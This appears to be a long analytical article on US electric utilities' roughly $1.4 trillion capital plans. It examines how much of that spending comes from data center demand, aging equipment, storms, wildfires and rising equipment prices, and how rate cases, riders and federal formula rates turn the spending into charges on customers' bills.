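The AEP row uses the figures from the main text of PowerLines' report. Appendix C lists $36 billion for AEP's transmission and distribution, while the text gives $47 billion. Only the text's figures add up to $72 billion. Correcting the appendix would raise the national share for transmission and distribution from 49 to 50 percent.

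Duke and Entergy plan to spend more on power plants than on wires, while AEP plans to spend over twice as much on wires as on plants. The difference probably has more to do with which companies own plants than with how many data centers they expect. Nearly half of Southern's plan falls into neither category, so its figures for plants and wires may be incomplete.

The size of a utility's spending plan is a poor guide to its data center demand. Xcel had a $60 billion plan and expected to double its contracted data center capacity from 3 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2027. AEP had more than nine times that much load under contract in early 2026, but its plan was only a fifth larger. Xcel's chief executive, Bob Frenzel, linked his company's plan to electrification as well as data centers.

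### How reliable the forecasts are

Utilities have badly misjudged demand before. In the early 1970s they expected it to keep growing at about 7 percent a year. When growth slowed, they cancelled many of the plants they had ordered, including about 100 nuclear reactors. Demand stayed almost flat from the mid-2000s until about 2020, which planners again had not expected.

This history is an imperfect guide to data center demand. The older forecasts mostly extended trends across millions of customers, while much of the growth utilities now expect comes from a few very large projects. Forecasters can check whether each project has land, a contract and a source of power, but a single failed project would remove far more load from the forecast at once.

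About 2 gigawatts of data centers came online in AEP's territory in the third quarter of 2025, according to Utility Dive, or about 8 gigawatts a year at that pace. To connect all 84 gigawatts, AEP would need to average about 20 gigawatts a year to finish by the end of 2030, or almost 14 to finish by the end of 2032. One quarter is limited evidence, and the pace could rise as large sites open, but it would have to more than double to meet the 2030 schedule.

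Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. ERCOT now assesses large connection requests in groups, partly to separate committed projects from speculative ones. AEP told investors that about 205 gigawatts of requests had qualified for the initial group in ERCOT's preliminary review. The Texas grid's record demand through the end of 2025 was about 85 gigawatts. If every project in the group went ahead at full size, peak demand would more than triple. Growth that large seems very unlikely by 2032, even though these requests had already passed some checks.

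The supply of equipment and workers also limits how fast load can grow. Fehrman described turbines as a scarce resource that would become more valuable. In its May results, AEP lists shortages of labor, materials and equipment among the risks to completing its capital plan. It also warns that the timing of new load in Texas is "highly dependent" on generation that other companies have to build. Customers there could still be waiting for power even if AEP finishes its lines on time.

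The turbine shortage may be easing. Utility Dive reported in October 2026 that orders at GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had slowed, although this could also mean that many buyers had already reserved what they needed. The same newsletter cited a report from the equipment maker Hubbell that data center purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80 percent since 2025. Developers are evidently building on a large scale, so the doubts about AEP's figures are mostly about how much load will arrive and when.

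Bank of America's analysts project that data center demand will outpace utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030, according to *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026). This projected shortfall is compatible with doubts about the load forecasts. If nobody fills the gap, some of the projected demand will arrive late or not at all. The gap could also be overstated if duplicate requests inflate the estimate of demand.

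If the analysts are roughly right, utilities could lose many data center projects and still find customers for the power plants they build. That is less reassuring for individual utilities than for the country. If the customer for a substation in New Haven withdraws, AEP would need to find another one nearby, because the substation can't serve a data center in Texas.

### Data centers that generate their own power

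The Bank of America analysts expect the shortage to make data centers rely more on on-site gas-fired generation and batteries. A data center with its own generators can open before the utility finishes the plants or lines needed to serve it. Batteries can help when the grid is short of power for only a few hours.

The effect of on-site power on a utility's spending depends on how long the customer uses it. Some customers want it only until they can connect to the grid, so the utility still builds the same equipment, perhaps a little later. AEP told investors that it offers this kind of arrangement and is discussing it with customers in West Virginia. If a data center keeps its own supply permanently, the utility may not need to build new power plants for it. The utility might still need to build a line if the customer wants the grid as a backup, but it would sell much less electricity over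 that line.

Utilities can also invest in on-site power themselves. AEP and a hyperscaler are planning to install fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it, at a data center site in Cheyenne, Wyoming. In May, AEP listed the project among more than $10 billion of possible investments outside its $78 billion plan. Wyoming is not one of the eleven states where AEP runs utilities, so the project would add to the company's growth without expanding its own grid.

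The fuel cells must be ready by the end of 2028 to qualify for a federal tax credit, but the project has already run into delays. In the summer of 2026, AEP agreed to give the customer more time in return for compensation. If the Cheyenne site does not go ahead, the customer can install the fuel cells somewhere else.

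## Spending on old equipment, storms, wildfires and higher prices

PowerLines calculated the 49 percent share for transmission and distribution from the plans of only 29 companies, which total about $950 billion.

The remaining 22 companies plan to spend about $405 billion. Several of the largest, including Con Edison, National Grid and Eversource, own few or no power plants, so the national share spent on wires is probably higher than 49 percent. NextEra has the opposite effect because it builds a lot of generation.

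Individual companies differ far more than the average suggests.

| Company | Generation | Transmission and distribution | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entergy | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| WEC Energy | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Duke | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Pacific Gas & Electric | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| Exelon | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| FirstEnergy | 1% | 98% | 1% |

Much of this depends on state law. Entergy and Duke mostly operate where the local utility owns the power plants, while FirstEnergy mostly operates where other companies own them. Ohio law bars the state's utilities from owning regulated generation.

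The "other" category totals about $200 billion, but $11 billion of that seems to be the transmission and distribution money missing from AEP's entry in the appendix. Some of the rest is for gas. NiSource, which has a large gas business, has $16 billion of its $28.4 billion plan in this category. Many gas utilities are spending mainly to replace and modernize pipelines, according to S&P Global, so the category also includes a good deal of spending to replace old equipment.

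The split also doesn't show why a utility is buying something. Entergy's 57 percent, for example, could include both plants for new customers and replacements for old plants.

### Old lines and substations

FirstEnergy, which serves parts of six states from New Jersey to Ohio, expects much of its transmission system to reach the end of its useful life over the next decade. PowerLines puts the share at 60 to 70 percent of the company's "entire system," which is too broad. In the transcript of FirstEnergy's *FE Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, an executive gave that range in answer to a question about transmission. The prepared remarks were more precise, giving about 70 percent of the transmission lines and 30 percent of the substation assets. Neither figure covers the local distribution wires.

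"End of life" is also a looser term than it sounds. In planning documents published by PJM (2026), which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC, FirstEnergy describes two lines in northeastern Ohio that are about 96 years old as "approaching end of life". Lines that old will have to be replaced eventually, but a utility evidently has a lot of choice about when.

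FirstEnergy told analysts it had spent $17 billion since 2014 replacing aging transmission equipment, and that this work had addressed about a third of its lines and major substation assets. At the same average cost, the other two-thirds would take about $34 billion more, not counting price increases.

The company's $36 billion plan includes $19 billion for transmission. About $4 billion of that is for regional projects that PJM awarded to the company, and an executive described projects of this kind as "all demand driven". Much of the remaining $15 billion is for old equipment. Few companies give investors even this much detail.

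FirstEnergy (2026) said in a press release the day before the call that the same investments would "prepare for future demand", so the finance chief's "100%" remark about reliability and resilience can't be read as ruling out growth.

Other companies also have more than one reason for their spending. NorthWestern Energy has assigned about 70 percent of its plan, or $2.3 billion, to transmission and distribution, mainly "to reverse the trend in aging infrastructure", though the work will also add capacity. Southern California Edison has set aside 22 percent of its distribution investment specifically for replacing infrastructure.

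### Storms and wildfires

Utilities spend money repairing storm damage and strengthening equipment against future storms, and both can count as capital spending. After Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, Entergy estimated that restoring power would cost $460 million to $560 million. Most of that was capital spending, presumably because crews had to install new poles and wires.

Entergy has also proposed to strengthen its grid in advance. PowerLines reports that its Louisiana subsidiary filed a ten-year, $5 billion resilience plan and its New Orleans subsidiary a $1 billion plan over a similar period. The two plans, which customers would pay for, average $600 million a year combined, compared with almost $11 billion a year for Entergy's whole capital plan. The company intends to spend about ten times as much on power plants as on these two programs. Weather explains only a small part of Entergy's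 planned spending, although PowerLines uses the company as its main example of weather-driven spending.

The same is true of CenterPoint Energy, the electricity distributor in Houston. Hurricane Beryl hit the city in July 2024, three years after Winter Storm Uri caused long blackouts across Texas. In response to such events, CenterPoint plans to spend nearly $3.2 billion on its distribution system over four years, just under a tenth of its $33.1 billion plan.

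The best national figure comes from EEI, whose members put $30 billion of the $178.2 billion they invested in 2024, or 17 percent, into adaptation, hardening and resilience, according to Power Magazine. Hardening means making equipment more resistant to bad weather, for example by using stronger poles or burying lines. The same share of the $1.4 trillion would be about $230 billion, but this is only a rough guide because a utility that replaces a rotten pole with a stronger one can count the whole cost as hardening.

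Severe storms and hurricanes that did at least $1 billion of damage averaged 18 a year in 2021 to 2025, up from eight a year in 2011 to 2015, according to *Caught in the Current* (Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group. Some of that increase probably reflects more buildings in exposed places rather than worse weather. The distinction matters less to a utility because it has to serve those buildings.

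Capital plans leave out some storm costs. Duke's Florida utility spent an estimated $1.1 billion recovering from the hurricanes of 2024 and added a surcharge of about $31 a month to the average household's bill for a year. A capital plan for 2026 to 2030 would not include that spending.

Wildfire costs are concentrated in California. In 2018 equipment belonging to Pacific Gas & Electric sparked the Camp Fire, the deadliest in the state's history. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues report that California's three large investor-owned utilities spent $16 billion on preventing fires and $11 billion on liability insurance from 2019 to 2023. They estimate that this added 3.3 to 5.0 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour by 2025, and they attribute 40 percent of the rise in the state's rates through 2024 to wildfire expenses.

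Wildfires have raised Californian bills by more than the utilities' capital plans suggest, because insurance and most tree trimming are operating costs, which those plans leave out. PowerLines doesn't say how much of Pacific Gas & Electric's $73.5 billion plan is for wildfire work, but the company's heavy spending on wires is consistent with a large share.

There is some evidence that preventing wildfires saves money. *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* (Millican, Arent and Sandalow, 2026), a Columbia University paper that Google's charitable arm helped fund, cites an analysis of fires that start when vegetation hits power lines. According to the analysis, these fires would have cost 4.5 times as much in 2022 and 2023 without Pacific Gas & Electric's precautions. This supports the precautions as a whole, but it doesn't show that the expensive ones, such as burying lines, were worth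 more than the cheap ones.

Twelve other western states now have laws that require or support utility wildfire plans, up from two in 2019.

### Higher prices for the same equipment

A capital plan can also grow because prices rise. From 2019 to early 2026, according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues, producer prices rose 152 percent for wire and cable, 89 percent for transformers, 82 percent for switchgear (the equipment that switches and protects circuits) and 49 percent for wooden poles. Consumer prices rose about 30 percent over the same period.

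Suppose a utility replaces the same number of old transformers every year, and in 2019 this cost $40 million for the transformers and $60 million for labor and everything else. If transformer prices rose 89 percent and the other costs rose as much as consumer prices, the same job would now cost about $154 million. The utility would report 54 percent more capital spending without replacing any more transformers. Even after adjusting for general inflation, its spending would be up 18 percent.

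The 40 percent share for equipment is an assumption, but the example shows the rough scale. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues found that investor-owned utilities' annual capital spending on distribution had risen 35 percent, or more than $14 billion, since 2019 after adjusting for inflation. Higher equipment prices could plausibly explain a large part of that increase.

The cost of power plants has risen even faster. According to filings with regulators, gas turbine projects due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost about $1,000 to $1,400 per kilowatt, while those due in 2030 cost $2,000 to $2,500. FirstEnergy expects to pay $2.5 billion, or almost $2,100 per kilowatt, for a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant in West Virginia that it plans to open in 2031. At the prices for 2026 and 2027 projects, the same plant would have cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

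PowerLines reports that utilities also blamed labor costs, uncertainty about tariffs and high interest rates, but it gives no figures for any of them. Tariffs would raise the price of imported equipment, so the price indexes should already capture some of their effect. Interest rates mostly affect what customers pay for an asset over its life, and they enter the capital plan only if the utility adds its financing costs during construction to the price of the asset. The effect on customers can still be large. FirstEnergy says the low-interest federal loan it has applied for, which would cover half the cost of its gas plant, would save customers more than $200 million over 30 years.

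Inflation probably explains more of the growth in spending since 2019 than of the 21 percent increase in a single year, because most of the rise in equipment prices was already in the previous year's plans. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues describe the pressure on equipment prices as flat at best, so transformers are still expensive but not necessarily much more expensive than a year ago. FirstEnergy told analysts that distribution equipment was starting to become easier to get. Gas turbines are the main exception.

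Data centers are partly responsible for that exception. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues attribute the backlog of turbine orders to the rush to build gas plants for them, and see the same thing starting to happen with large transformers. So a utility that replaces an old coal plant with a gas plant pays more because of data centers, even if it has none in its territory.

### What Berkeley Lab found about spending since 2019

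Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has done the most thorough work on why utility costs have risen, publishing a study in *The Electricity Journal* in 2025 and updating its data in 2026. Slides on the 2025 study from Berkeley Lab (2026) show that investor-owned utilities spent more on transmission and distribution in 2024 than in 2019, after inflation, while their generation costs fell. Distribution spending rose across most of the country, and the slides list aging equipment, grid hardening and supply-chain problems as reasons.

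This is good evidence that utilities had begun spending more on wires before the current forecasts of data center demand. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues likewise conclude that load growth was not a major cause of higher prices nationally through 2025, though it was in PJM's region. The two sources are not fully independent, because Donohoo-Vallett also co-wrote Berkeley Lab's 2026 update and the Rhodium study uses much of the same data.

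Generation costs had fallen partly because they include fuel, but capital spending on generation was already growing. Millican and colleagues, drawing on the update, report that this spending rose 13 percent after inflation in both 2023 and 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. Compounded, that is 56 percent in three years. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that generation's share of the industry's capital spending had risen for four years in a row. The timing fits growing demand, although some of the new plants replace old ones.

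Utilities plan to spend about $138 billion on transmission from 2026 to 2028, according to EEI figures that S&P Global reported in July. The Electric Transmission Competition Coalition, a consumer group, calculated that average yearly spending would be roughly double that of the previous nine years. The comparison probably does not adjust for inflation.

Berkeley Lab also found that fuel and wholesale power were a main cause of higher prices in 21 states in 2025, distribution in 16, generation investment and transmission in 11 each, and storm recovery in nine. Like PowerLines' count of companies, this count of states does not show how much money each cause involved. It also covers prices, which respond to spending only after a delay and depend on other things. For example, Utility Dive reported that falling electricity sales also pushed prices up in California, New York and New England.

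Average US electricity prices have risen less than the public debate might suggest. After inflation, they were 3 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019 and 6 percent lower than in 2010. But prices rose 2.6 percent in 2025 alone, and customers are not yet paying for much of the spending in the new plans.

### How much of the increase comes from data centers

In Fortune, Blum (2026) called the data center boom "the leading cause of new spending growth nationwide". PowerLines' tally can't establish this because it counts companies rather than dollars.

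The revisions to individual companies' plans are better evidence. In April 2026, Lehmann and colleagues at S&P Global forecast about 9 percent more spending for 2026 to 2028 than they had in December, an increase of roughly $67 billion. Because both forecasts cover the same three years, a change of period can't explain the difference. Southern's spending rose by about $15 billion, Sempra's by $11 billion and Entergy's by $4.5 billion, which together equal 46 percent of the net increase. (The forecast also describes Southern's increase as 34 percent, which doesn't match its dollar figures. If the percentage is right, the three companies' share is about 43 percent.)

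Lehmann and colleagues link all three increases to growing demand, only some of which comes from data centers. Sempra needs new lines in Texas for oil and gas operations as well. Entergy expects data centers to account for about 60 percent of the growth among its large industrial customers through 2029.

FirstEnergy's plan grew by $8 billion, with $5 billion for transmission and $3 billion for distribution. The distribution money was largely for reliability and basic upgrades. The company said it had left the 13 gigawatts of data centers then in its pipeline out of the plan, and that each gigawatt would add about $250 million of transmission spending once customers committed to it. Eversource raised its plan by $3.6 billion, mostly for gas and electricity distribution, and cited aging equipment and state safety rules.

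Demand growth is therefore probably the largest cause of the recent increase, and data centers are probably the largest part of that growth. But data centers may not explain most of the 21 percent increase, because about a quarter of it seems to come from the later period the new plans cover, and another part comes from higher prices, old equipment and weather. Nobody has published a national breakdown by cause in dollars.

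Better disclosure would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because some projects have more than one cause. The copper wires on the 96-year-old lines in Ohio can carry relatively little current. Suppose new lines of the same capacity would cost $100 million, and larger ones that could also serve a data center would cost $130 million. The data center's share could be the extra $30 million. But if FirstEnergy would otherwise have kept the old lines for another ten years, the data center is the reason for spending any of the $130 million now. Dividing the cost according to how much of the capacity each customer uses would give a third answer.

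Federal accounting data can't resolve this because utilities report what they bought, such as poles or transformers, but not why. Planning documents do give reasons, but often several at once. PJM's *FirstEnergy Supplemental Projects* (2026) lists both equipment condition and "operational flexibility and efficiency" as drivers of work at the Babb substation.

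## How a capital plan becomes a charge on customers' bills

A utility normally has to plan a project, build it and justify its cost in a rate case before customers pay for it, and the cost can change at each step. Duke's customers, for example, did not start paying more when the company told investors it would spend $102.8 billion.

In many states, the utility first files a long-range plan with its commission. An integrated resource plan describes how the utility expects to meet demand over 10 to 20 years, and a distribution plan covers the local wires. Before building a large power plant or transmission line, the utility usually also needs a certificate from the commission, which decides whether customers need the project. Smaller projects get less scrutiny in advance. PowerLines notes that few states require comprehensive distribution plans, so many commissions probably don't examine spending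 on poles and substations closely until the utility has built them.

The utility pays for construction with money from lenders and shareholders. Once the project is in service, the utility can ask in its next rate case to add the cost to its rate base. Utilities have typically filed a rate case every two to five years, according to PowerLines' *Utility Bills Are Rising Q2 2026* (2026), and each case often takes months. The utility sets out its costs for a "test year", which can be a recent period or a forecast. Many cases end in a settlement between the utility and its challengers, and the commission can approve, change or reject that settlement.

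A utility and its opponents can disagree widely about how large an increase is justified. Duke asked North Carolina's commission for $1.7 billion to strengthen its grid against severe weather and serve a growing population. The request could raise bills by up to 18 percent. The state's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, filed 700 pages of testimony arguing that the increase could cost customers $1.4 billion in unnecessary charges over two years.

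The rates set in a rate case usually stay in place until the next one. A utility that opens a substation a month after its new rates take effect may wait years to earn a return on it. This delay, called regulatory lag, gives utilities a reason to control their costs between cases and to look for ways to charge customers sooner.

### The revenue requirement and a $1 billion example

Commissions calculate the revenue requirement with a formula:

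Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Customers repay the original cost of an asset over its life through depreciation charges. The allowed return covers lenders' interest and shareholders' profit on the part not yet repaid.

Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion transmission line with a 40-year life. It borrows half the money at 5 percent and raises the other half from shareholders, and the commission allows a 9.7 percent return on their investment. The utility pays income tax at 25 percent.

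In the first year, customers pay $25 million of depreciation (one-fortieth of the cost), $25 million of interest on the $500 million of debt, and $48.5 million of profit on the $500 million of equity. Shareholders should have that profit left after tax, so the utility has to collect about $64.7 million before tax, and customers pay the extra $16.2 million. The total is about $115 million.

The charge falls each year because depreciation shrinks the rate base.

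| Year | Depreciation ($ million) | Interest ($ million) | Shareholders' return ($ million) | Income tax ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 48.5 | 16.2 | 114.7 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 19.4 | 37.6 | 12.5 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.5 | 72.1 |
| 40 | 25.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 27.2 |
| All 40 years | 1,000 | 513 | 994 | 331 | 2,838 |

Over 40 years, customers pay about $2.8 billion for a $1 billion line, before operating costs and property tax. A dollar paid in year 40 is worth much less than a dollar today, so if inflation is 3 percent a year, the payments add up to about $1.8 billion in today's money. Most of the $800 million above the line's cost compensates lenders and shareholders for waiting decades to get their money back, though whether 9.7 percent is a fair rate for that is disputed.

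If the utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year and spreads the cost evenly across them, the line adds about 0.57 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour in its first year. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $5 more a month. In practice, households and factories pay different shares because commissions divide costs among classes of customers.

The example leaves out a common tax adjustment. Tax law lets utilities depreciate many assets faster than commissions allow when setting rates, which postpones some of their income tax. Commissions usually subtract the postponed tax from the rate base, so the real charges would be somewhat lower.

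### Why the example does not scale to $1.4 trillion

Applying the same arithmetic to the $1,355 billion in PowerLines' appendix would give the wrong estimate for several reasons, most of which make it too high. The result would be a first-year charge of about $155 billion, an increase of 28 percent over the about $553 billion that PowerLines calculates Americans spent on electricity in 2025.

The biggest problem is that it ignores the depreciation of older assets. Suppose the utility in the example also has $10 billion of existing equipment, which it depreciates by $400 million a year. The return and income tax that customers pay on that equipment fall by about $36 million each year, which offsets almost a third of the first-year charge for the new line. A utility that invests only as much as it depreciates doesn't increase its rate base.

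Growth in the rate base is therefore a better guide to future charges than total spending. PPL expects its $23 billion plan to increase its rate base by an average of 10.3 percent a year through 2029, or 48 percent over four years. Bills won't necessarily rise at the same rate, because they also cover fuel and wages.

The timing is also wrong, because utilities will spend the money over five years and some of the projects they start will not begin operating until after 2030. Some assets, such as software, last much less than 40 years, so customers repay their cost faster but pay less total return on them.

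Some of the $1,355 billion will never enter electricity rates, including spending on gas pipelines and on any wind farms NextEra builds under contract. Large customers sometimes pay for their own connections in advance, and commissions normally keep that money out of the rate base.

New equipment can also reduce other costs. A new power plant may burn less fuel than the one it replaces, and a new line may give a utility access to cheaper power. If electricity sales grow, the utility can spread its total costs over more kilowatt-hours. The effect on bills could still be large, but estimating it requires data on each company's existing rate base, retirements and expected sales, which PowerLines did not collect.

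Xcel's Public Service Company of Colorado asked for a $526 million rate increase in November 2025. According to S&P Global, the main reasons included $2.068 billion of additions to its distribution system. At the example's rate, those additions would cost customers about $237 million in the first year, or 45 percent of the request. The request also covered wildfire prevention and $283 million of deferrals, which are past costs that a commission has let a utility record and recover later. So even when a company blames capital spending for an increase, much of the money may be for something else.

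### Charging customers before a project opens

A utility incurs financing costs before an asset enters the rate base, because lenders and shareholders expect a return during construction. Traditionally, the utility adds these costs to the price of the asset, and customers start paying when the asset opens. Some states instead let the utility charge customers for the financing as it builds. Regulators call the money spent so far on an unfinished asset "construction work in progress."

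Suppose the utility spends the $1 billion in four payments of $250 million, one at the start of each year. If it adds its financing costs to the line's cost, the line enters the rate base at almost $1.2 billion. Customers pay nothing for it during construction and about $137 million in the first year of service.

If the utility charges for construction work in progress, customers pay about $224 million in return and income tax before the line opens. They then pay $115 million in its first year of service. Over the whole period they pay about $340 million less than under the traditional method, because they do not pay a return on four years of accumulated financing costs.

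Utilities can reasonably argue that this method lowers the total cost and avoids a sudden increase when a large plant opens. It also improves their cash flow, which may help them borrow more cheaply. But customers give up the use of their money sooner, and someone who moves away before the plant opens has paid for a service they never received. Customers also take on more risk, because if the utility cancels the project in its third year, they have already paid a return on a plant that will never operate.

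According to PowerLines' *Utility Bills Are Rising* (2026), a 2025 Arkansas law lets utilities charge customers for certain investments before they finish them, even if they eventually abandon the projects. The main protection for customers is a requirement that rates stay at least 10 percent below the national average. This caps rates, but it does little to stop a utility with low rates from charging for a bad project.

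PowerLines wants states to limit charges for construction work in progress. It doesn't estimate how much of the $1.4 trillion utilities could recover through these charges. The amount depends on rules that vary by state and sometimes by type of project.

### Riders and multiyear plans

A rider is a separate charge for a particular cost. A utility can usually update it without a full rate case. Many utilities recover fuel costs through a similar charge, with no profit added. Some have riders for storm repairs, new power plants or replacing old pipes. A rider for new equipment normally includes a return on the investment.

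Riders make sense for costs that are large and hard to predict. If the price of natural gas doubled and a utility had to wait three years to raise its rates, it could run out of cash. Riders make less sense for routine construction, because a utility that recovers its spending quickly has less reason to control it. A commission reviewing one rider may also miss savings elsewhere in the company that would have offset the cost.

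Storm charges can last for years. PowerLines reports that Entergy's customers in Louisiana are still paying for at least six storms, including Hurricane Isaac in 2012. In New Jersey, FirstEnergy's Jersey Central Power & Light asked in July 2026 to recover $476 million of past storm costs over ten years. Walton reported that the utility made this request alongside one for a $253 million increase in its base distribution rates, the ordinary rates set in a full rate case.

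A utility can also make its base rate request look smaller by moving costs into another charge. Rocky Mountain Power originally asked Utah's commission for a 30 percent increase. The commission separately let it charge 10 percent more to cover the rising cost of coal and gas, and the company reduced its main request to 18 percent. A customer who heard only that the request had fallen from 30 to 18 percent would have missed the separate 10 percent increase.

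Multiyear plans are another way to address regulatory lag. The commission approves a series of increases in advance, so the utility can add new assets each year without filing another case. These plans save time and make rates more predictable, but the commission has to rely more on forecasts of what the utility will build. S&P Global found that at least 16 of the rate cases utilities filed in 2025 proposed such a plan.

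### Federal formula rates for transmission

State commissions set only some of the charges on a bill. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the rates for most investor-owned transmission outside the main Texas grid. Many transmission owners use a formula rate. FERC approves the formula once, and the company then uses it to update its rate every year.

The company puts its expected costs for the coming year into the formula, including the cost of new lines and the return FERC allows on them. The result becomes its new transmission charge. After the year ends, the company compares the forecast with its actual costs and refunds or collects the difference. Utilities pass the charge on to the households they serve, and state commissions generally have to allow this.

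Customers and state officials can question the figures and file a formal challenge. However, FERC presumes that a company spent prudently unless a challenger raises serious doubt, and there is no full rate case in which the company has to defend every large project. FERC also lets the owners of some transmission projects earn a return during construction and recover their costs if they have to abandon a project for reasons beyond their control.

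This matters a great deal for a company like FirstEnergy, whose plan includes $19 billion for transmission. A new line can start adding to bills within about a year of opening, or even before it opens if FERC allows a return during construction. The increase may never appear in the rate request totals that PowerLines and S&P Global publish. S&P Global counts requests to state regulators and generally leaves out formula-based plans even at the state level, so its totals miss some of the most automatic increases.

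### How much utilities have requested

PowerLines counted $30.5 billion of electricity and gas rate increase requests in 2025, more than double the $15 billion it counted in 2024. S&P Global's research group RRA counted $22.06 billion in 2025, up 35 percent from $16.39 billion in 2024. Both describe 2025 as a record.

Most of the difference comes from Florida Power & Light's request, which PowerLines counted as $9 billion and RRA as $2.472 billion. The utility wanted to raise its annual revenue by $1.545 billion in 2026 and by another $927 million in 2027. Collecting the first increase for four years and the second for three would bring in about $9 billion. PowerLines almost certainly used this four-year total, although utilities state most rate requests as an increase in annual revenue.

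The Florida case accounts for $6.5 billion of the $8.4 billion gap between the two counts. PowerLines' historical chart also uses RRA's data through 2024 and its own figures afterward, so the apparent doubling partly reflects a change in method. RRA's figure of 35 percent is a better estimate of the growth. Utility Dive (2026) reported that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 2025 requests at $18 billion, which is close to RRA's $18.23 billion for electricity alone.

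RRA also found that utilities filed 135 cases in 2025, down from 156 the year before. The average request was therefore much larger. Adjusted for inflation, requests were higher still in the early 1980s, when utilities were paying for a boom in large power plants.

Utilities requested another $9.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $9.2 billion in the second, 26 percent more than a year earlier. They requested $4.5 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as in the same quarter of 2025. The total through September was $23.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Utility Rate Requests Total $23.1 Billion Through September* (2026). Regulators may approve much less than utilities requested.

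Requests in the first half of 2026 were probably about as high as a year before, and those in the third quarter were clearly higher. PowerLines wrote in July that the pace of requests was "accelerating, not slowing", but Howland reported that its own first-half totals had fallen from about $25 billion in 2025 to $18.6 billion in 2026. If PowerLines had counted the Florida request as RRA did, the 2025 figure would have been about $18.5 billion.

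Some of this money is for fuel rather than capital spending. Dominion's largest request in Virginia that spring was for $1.1 billion in fuel costs it had not yet recovered. Duke asked for more than $800 million in North Carolina after a cold winter raised its fuel costs. The two companies' fuel requests made up at least a fifth of the national total for the second quarter.

Oncor's $1.2 billion request in Texas is more closely tied to a capital plan. PowerLines attributes it largely to a five-year, $45 billion program to serve data centers and the oil and gas industry in the Permian Basin. At the rate in the $1 billion example, a $1.2 billion increase would cover the first-year cost of about $10 billion of new assets. Oncor will need considerably more revenue later if it carries out the whole program.

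If regulators approved 64 percent of the $18.23 billion of electricity requests that RRA counted in 2025, the increase would be about $11.7 billion, or 2 percent of what Americans already spend on electricity. Customers of the companies making the largest requests would face much bigger increases, and federal transmission charges would add to their bills.

### How much regulators have approved

Berkeley Lab found that regulators approved 64 percent of what electric utilities requested from 2021 to 2025, up from 52 percent over the previous 20 years. PowerLines separately calculated that regulators approved 58 percent of what utilities requested in 2023 and 2024. That is lower than Berkeley Lab's five-year average, so the approval rate hasn't risen steadily.

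Regulators rarely reject a request outright. PowerLines examined 83 requests from 2025 and found that regulators had rejected two, although nearly half were still pending at the start of 2026. Maine's regulators dismissed a $400 million request that year.

Regulators had approved $11.6 billion of increases by early February 2026, according to PowerLines figures cited in Moneywise's *Over 80 million Americans face tens of billions in energy rate hikes* (2026). That is 37 percent of the $31 billion requested in 2025. Many cases were still undecided, so 37 percent is not the approval rate.

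Regulators may have become more lenient, but higher costs could also explain the increase from 52 to 64 percent. Utilities' costs rose quickly after 2020, and it is harder for a commission to refuse a rate increase when the price of a transformer has gone up. A utility can also affect its approval rate by choosing how much to ask for. AES Indiana asked for $193 million and agreed to $91 million in a settlement. The company may have given up money it needed, or it may have asked for more than it expected to get.

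### What a partial approval means

Before a commission adds a project to the rate base, it can carry out a prudence review, in which it asks whether a reasonable manager would have made the same decision with the information available at the time. If a company built a power plant because every credible forecast showed rising demand, a later fall in demand does not make that decision imprudent. The commission may still find that the plant is not "used and useful," although states differ on how strictly they apply that test.

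The commission can also approve a project but reject part of its cost. Suppose it finds that mismanagement added $100 million to the cost of the $1 billion line. It would put $900 million in the rate base, and customers would pay about $103 million in the first year rather than $115 million. Shareholders would lose the other $100 million. Commissions disallowed much larger amounts in the 1980s, after many nuclear plants had cost far more than originally estimated.

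The threat of disallowance should discourage wasteful spending, but its effect is limited. Commission staff often have less information than the utility, and they usually review spending after the money is gone. A large disallowance can also make lenders demand higher interest rates, which customers may have to pay. If the commission approved the project before construction, its later review may cover only how well the utility carried out the work.

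Commissions often approve only part of a rate request for reasons unrelated to whether the spending was prudent. Suppose a utility with a $10 billion rate base, half of it financed by shareholders, asks for a $185 million revenue increase based on a 10.7 percent return on equity. If the commission allows 9.7 percent, the revenue requirement falls by about $67 million, of which $50 million is profit and $17 million is income tax. The utility then gets 64 percent of the increase it requested without the commission rejecting any projects.

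A commission can also reduce the increase it approves by predicting higher sales, spreading depreciation over more years or cutting the budget for salaries. Longer depreciation makes bills lower now but higher later, because the rate base shrinks more slowly and customers pay a return on it for longer. This delay counts the same as a permanent saving in the approval rate.

Florida approved $1.65 billion of the $2.472 billion rate increase that Florida Power & Light requested, or two-thirds. This does not mean the state rejected a third of the company's planned construction. Similarly, the national figure of 64 percent can't be applied to the $1.4 trillion to work out how much of that spending customers will pay for.

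A utility that gets less than it requested can also file again, and may ask for some of the refused money in the next case. Michigan regulators approved $242.4 million for DTE in February 2026, a year after approving $217 million. In April, DTE asked for around $500 million more, but promised not to request another increase for at least two years. Consumers Energy, the state's other large utility, won $276.6 million and asked for roughly $500 million more within months.

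### PowerLines' two correlations

PowerLines cites an R² of 0.96 between capital spending and residential electricity prices to suggest that the new plans will raise bills. EEI's spending figures and federal price data for 2016 to 2025 give the same result. But the same spending figures have an R² of about 0.94 with the consumer price index, which covers goods and services from groceries to rent.

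Utility construction obviously did not cause most of the increase in grocery prices. Construction spending, electricity prices and grocery prices have all trended upward, and general inflation directly affects both series in PowerLines' chart because it raises the cost of building a power line and the price of electricity.

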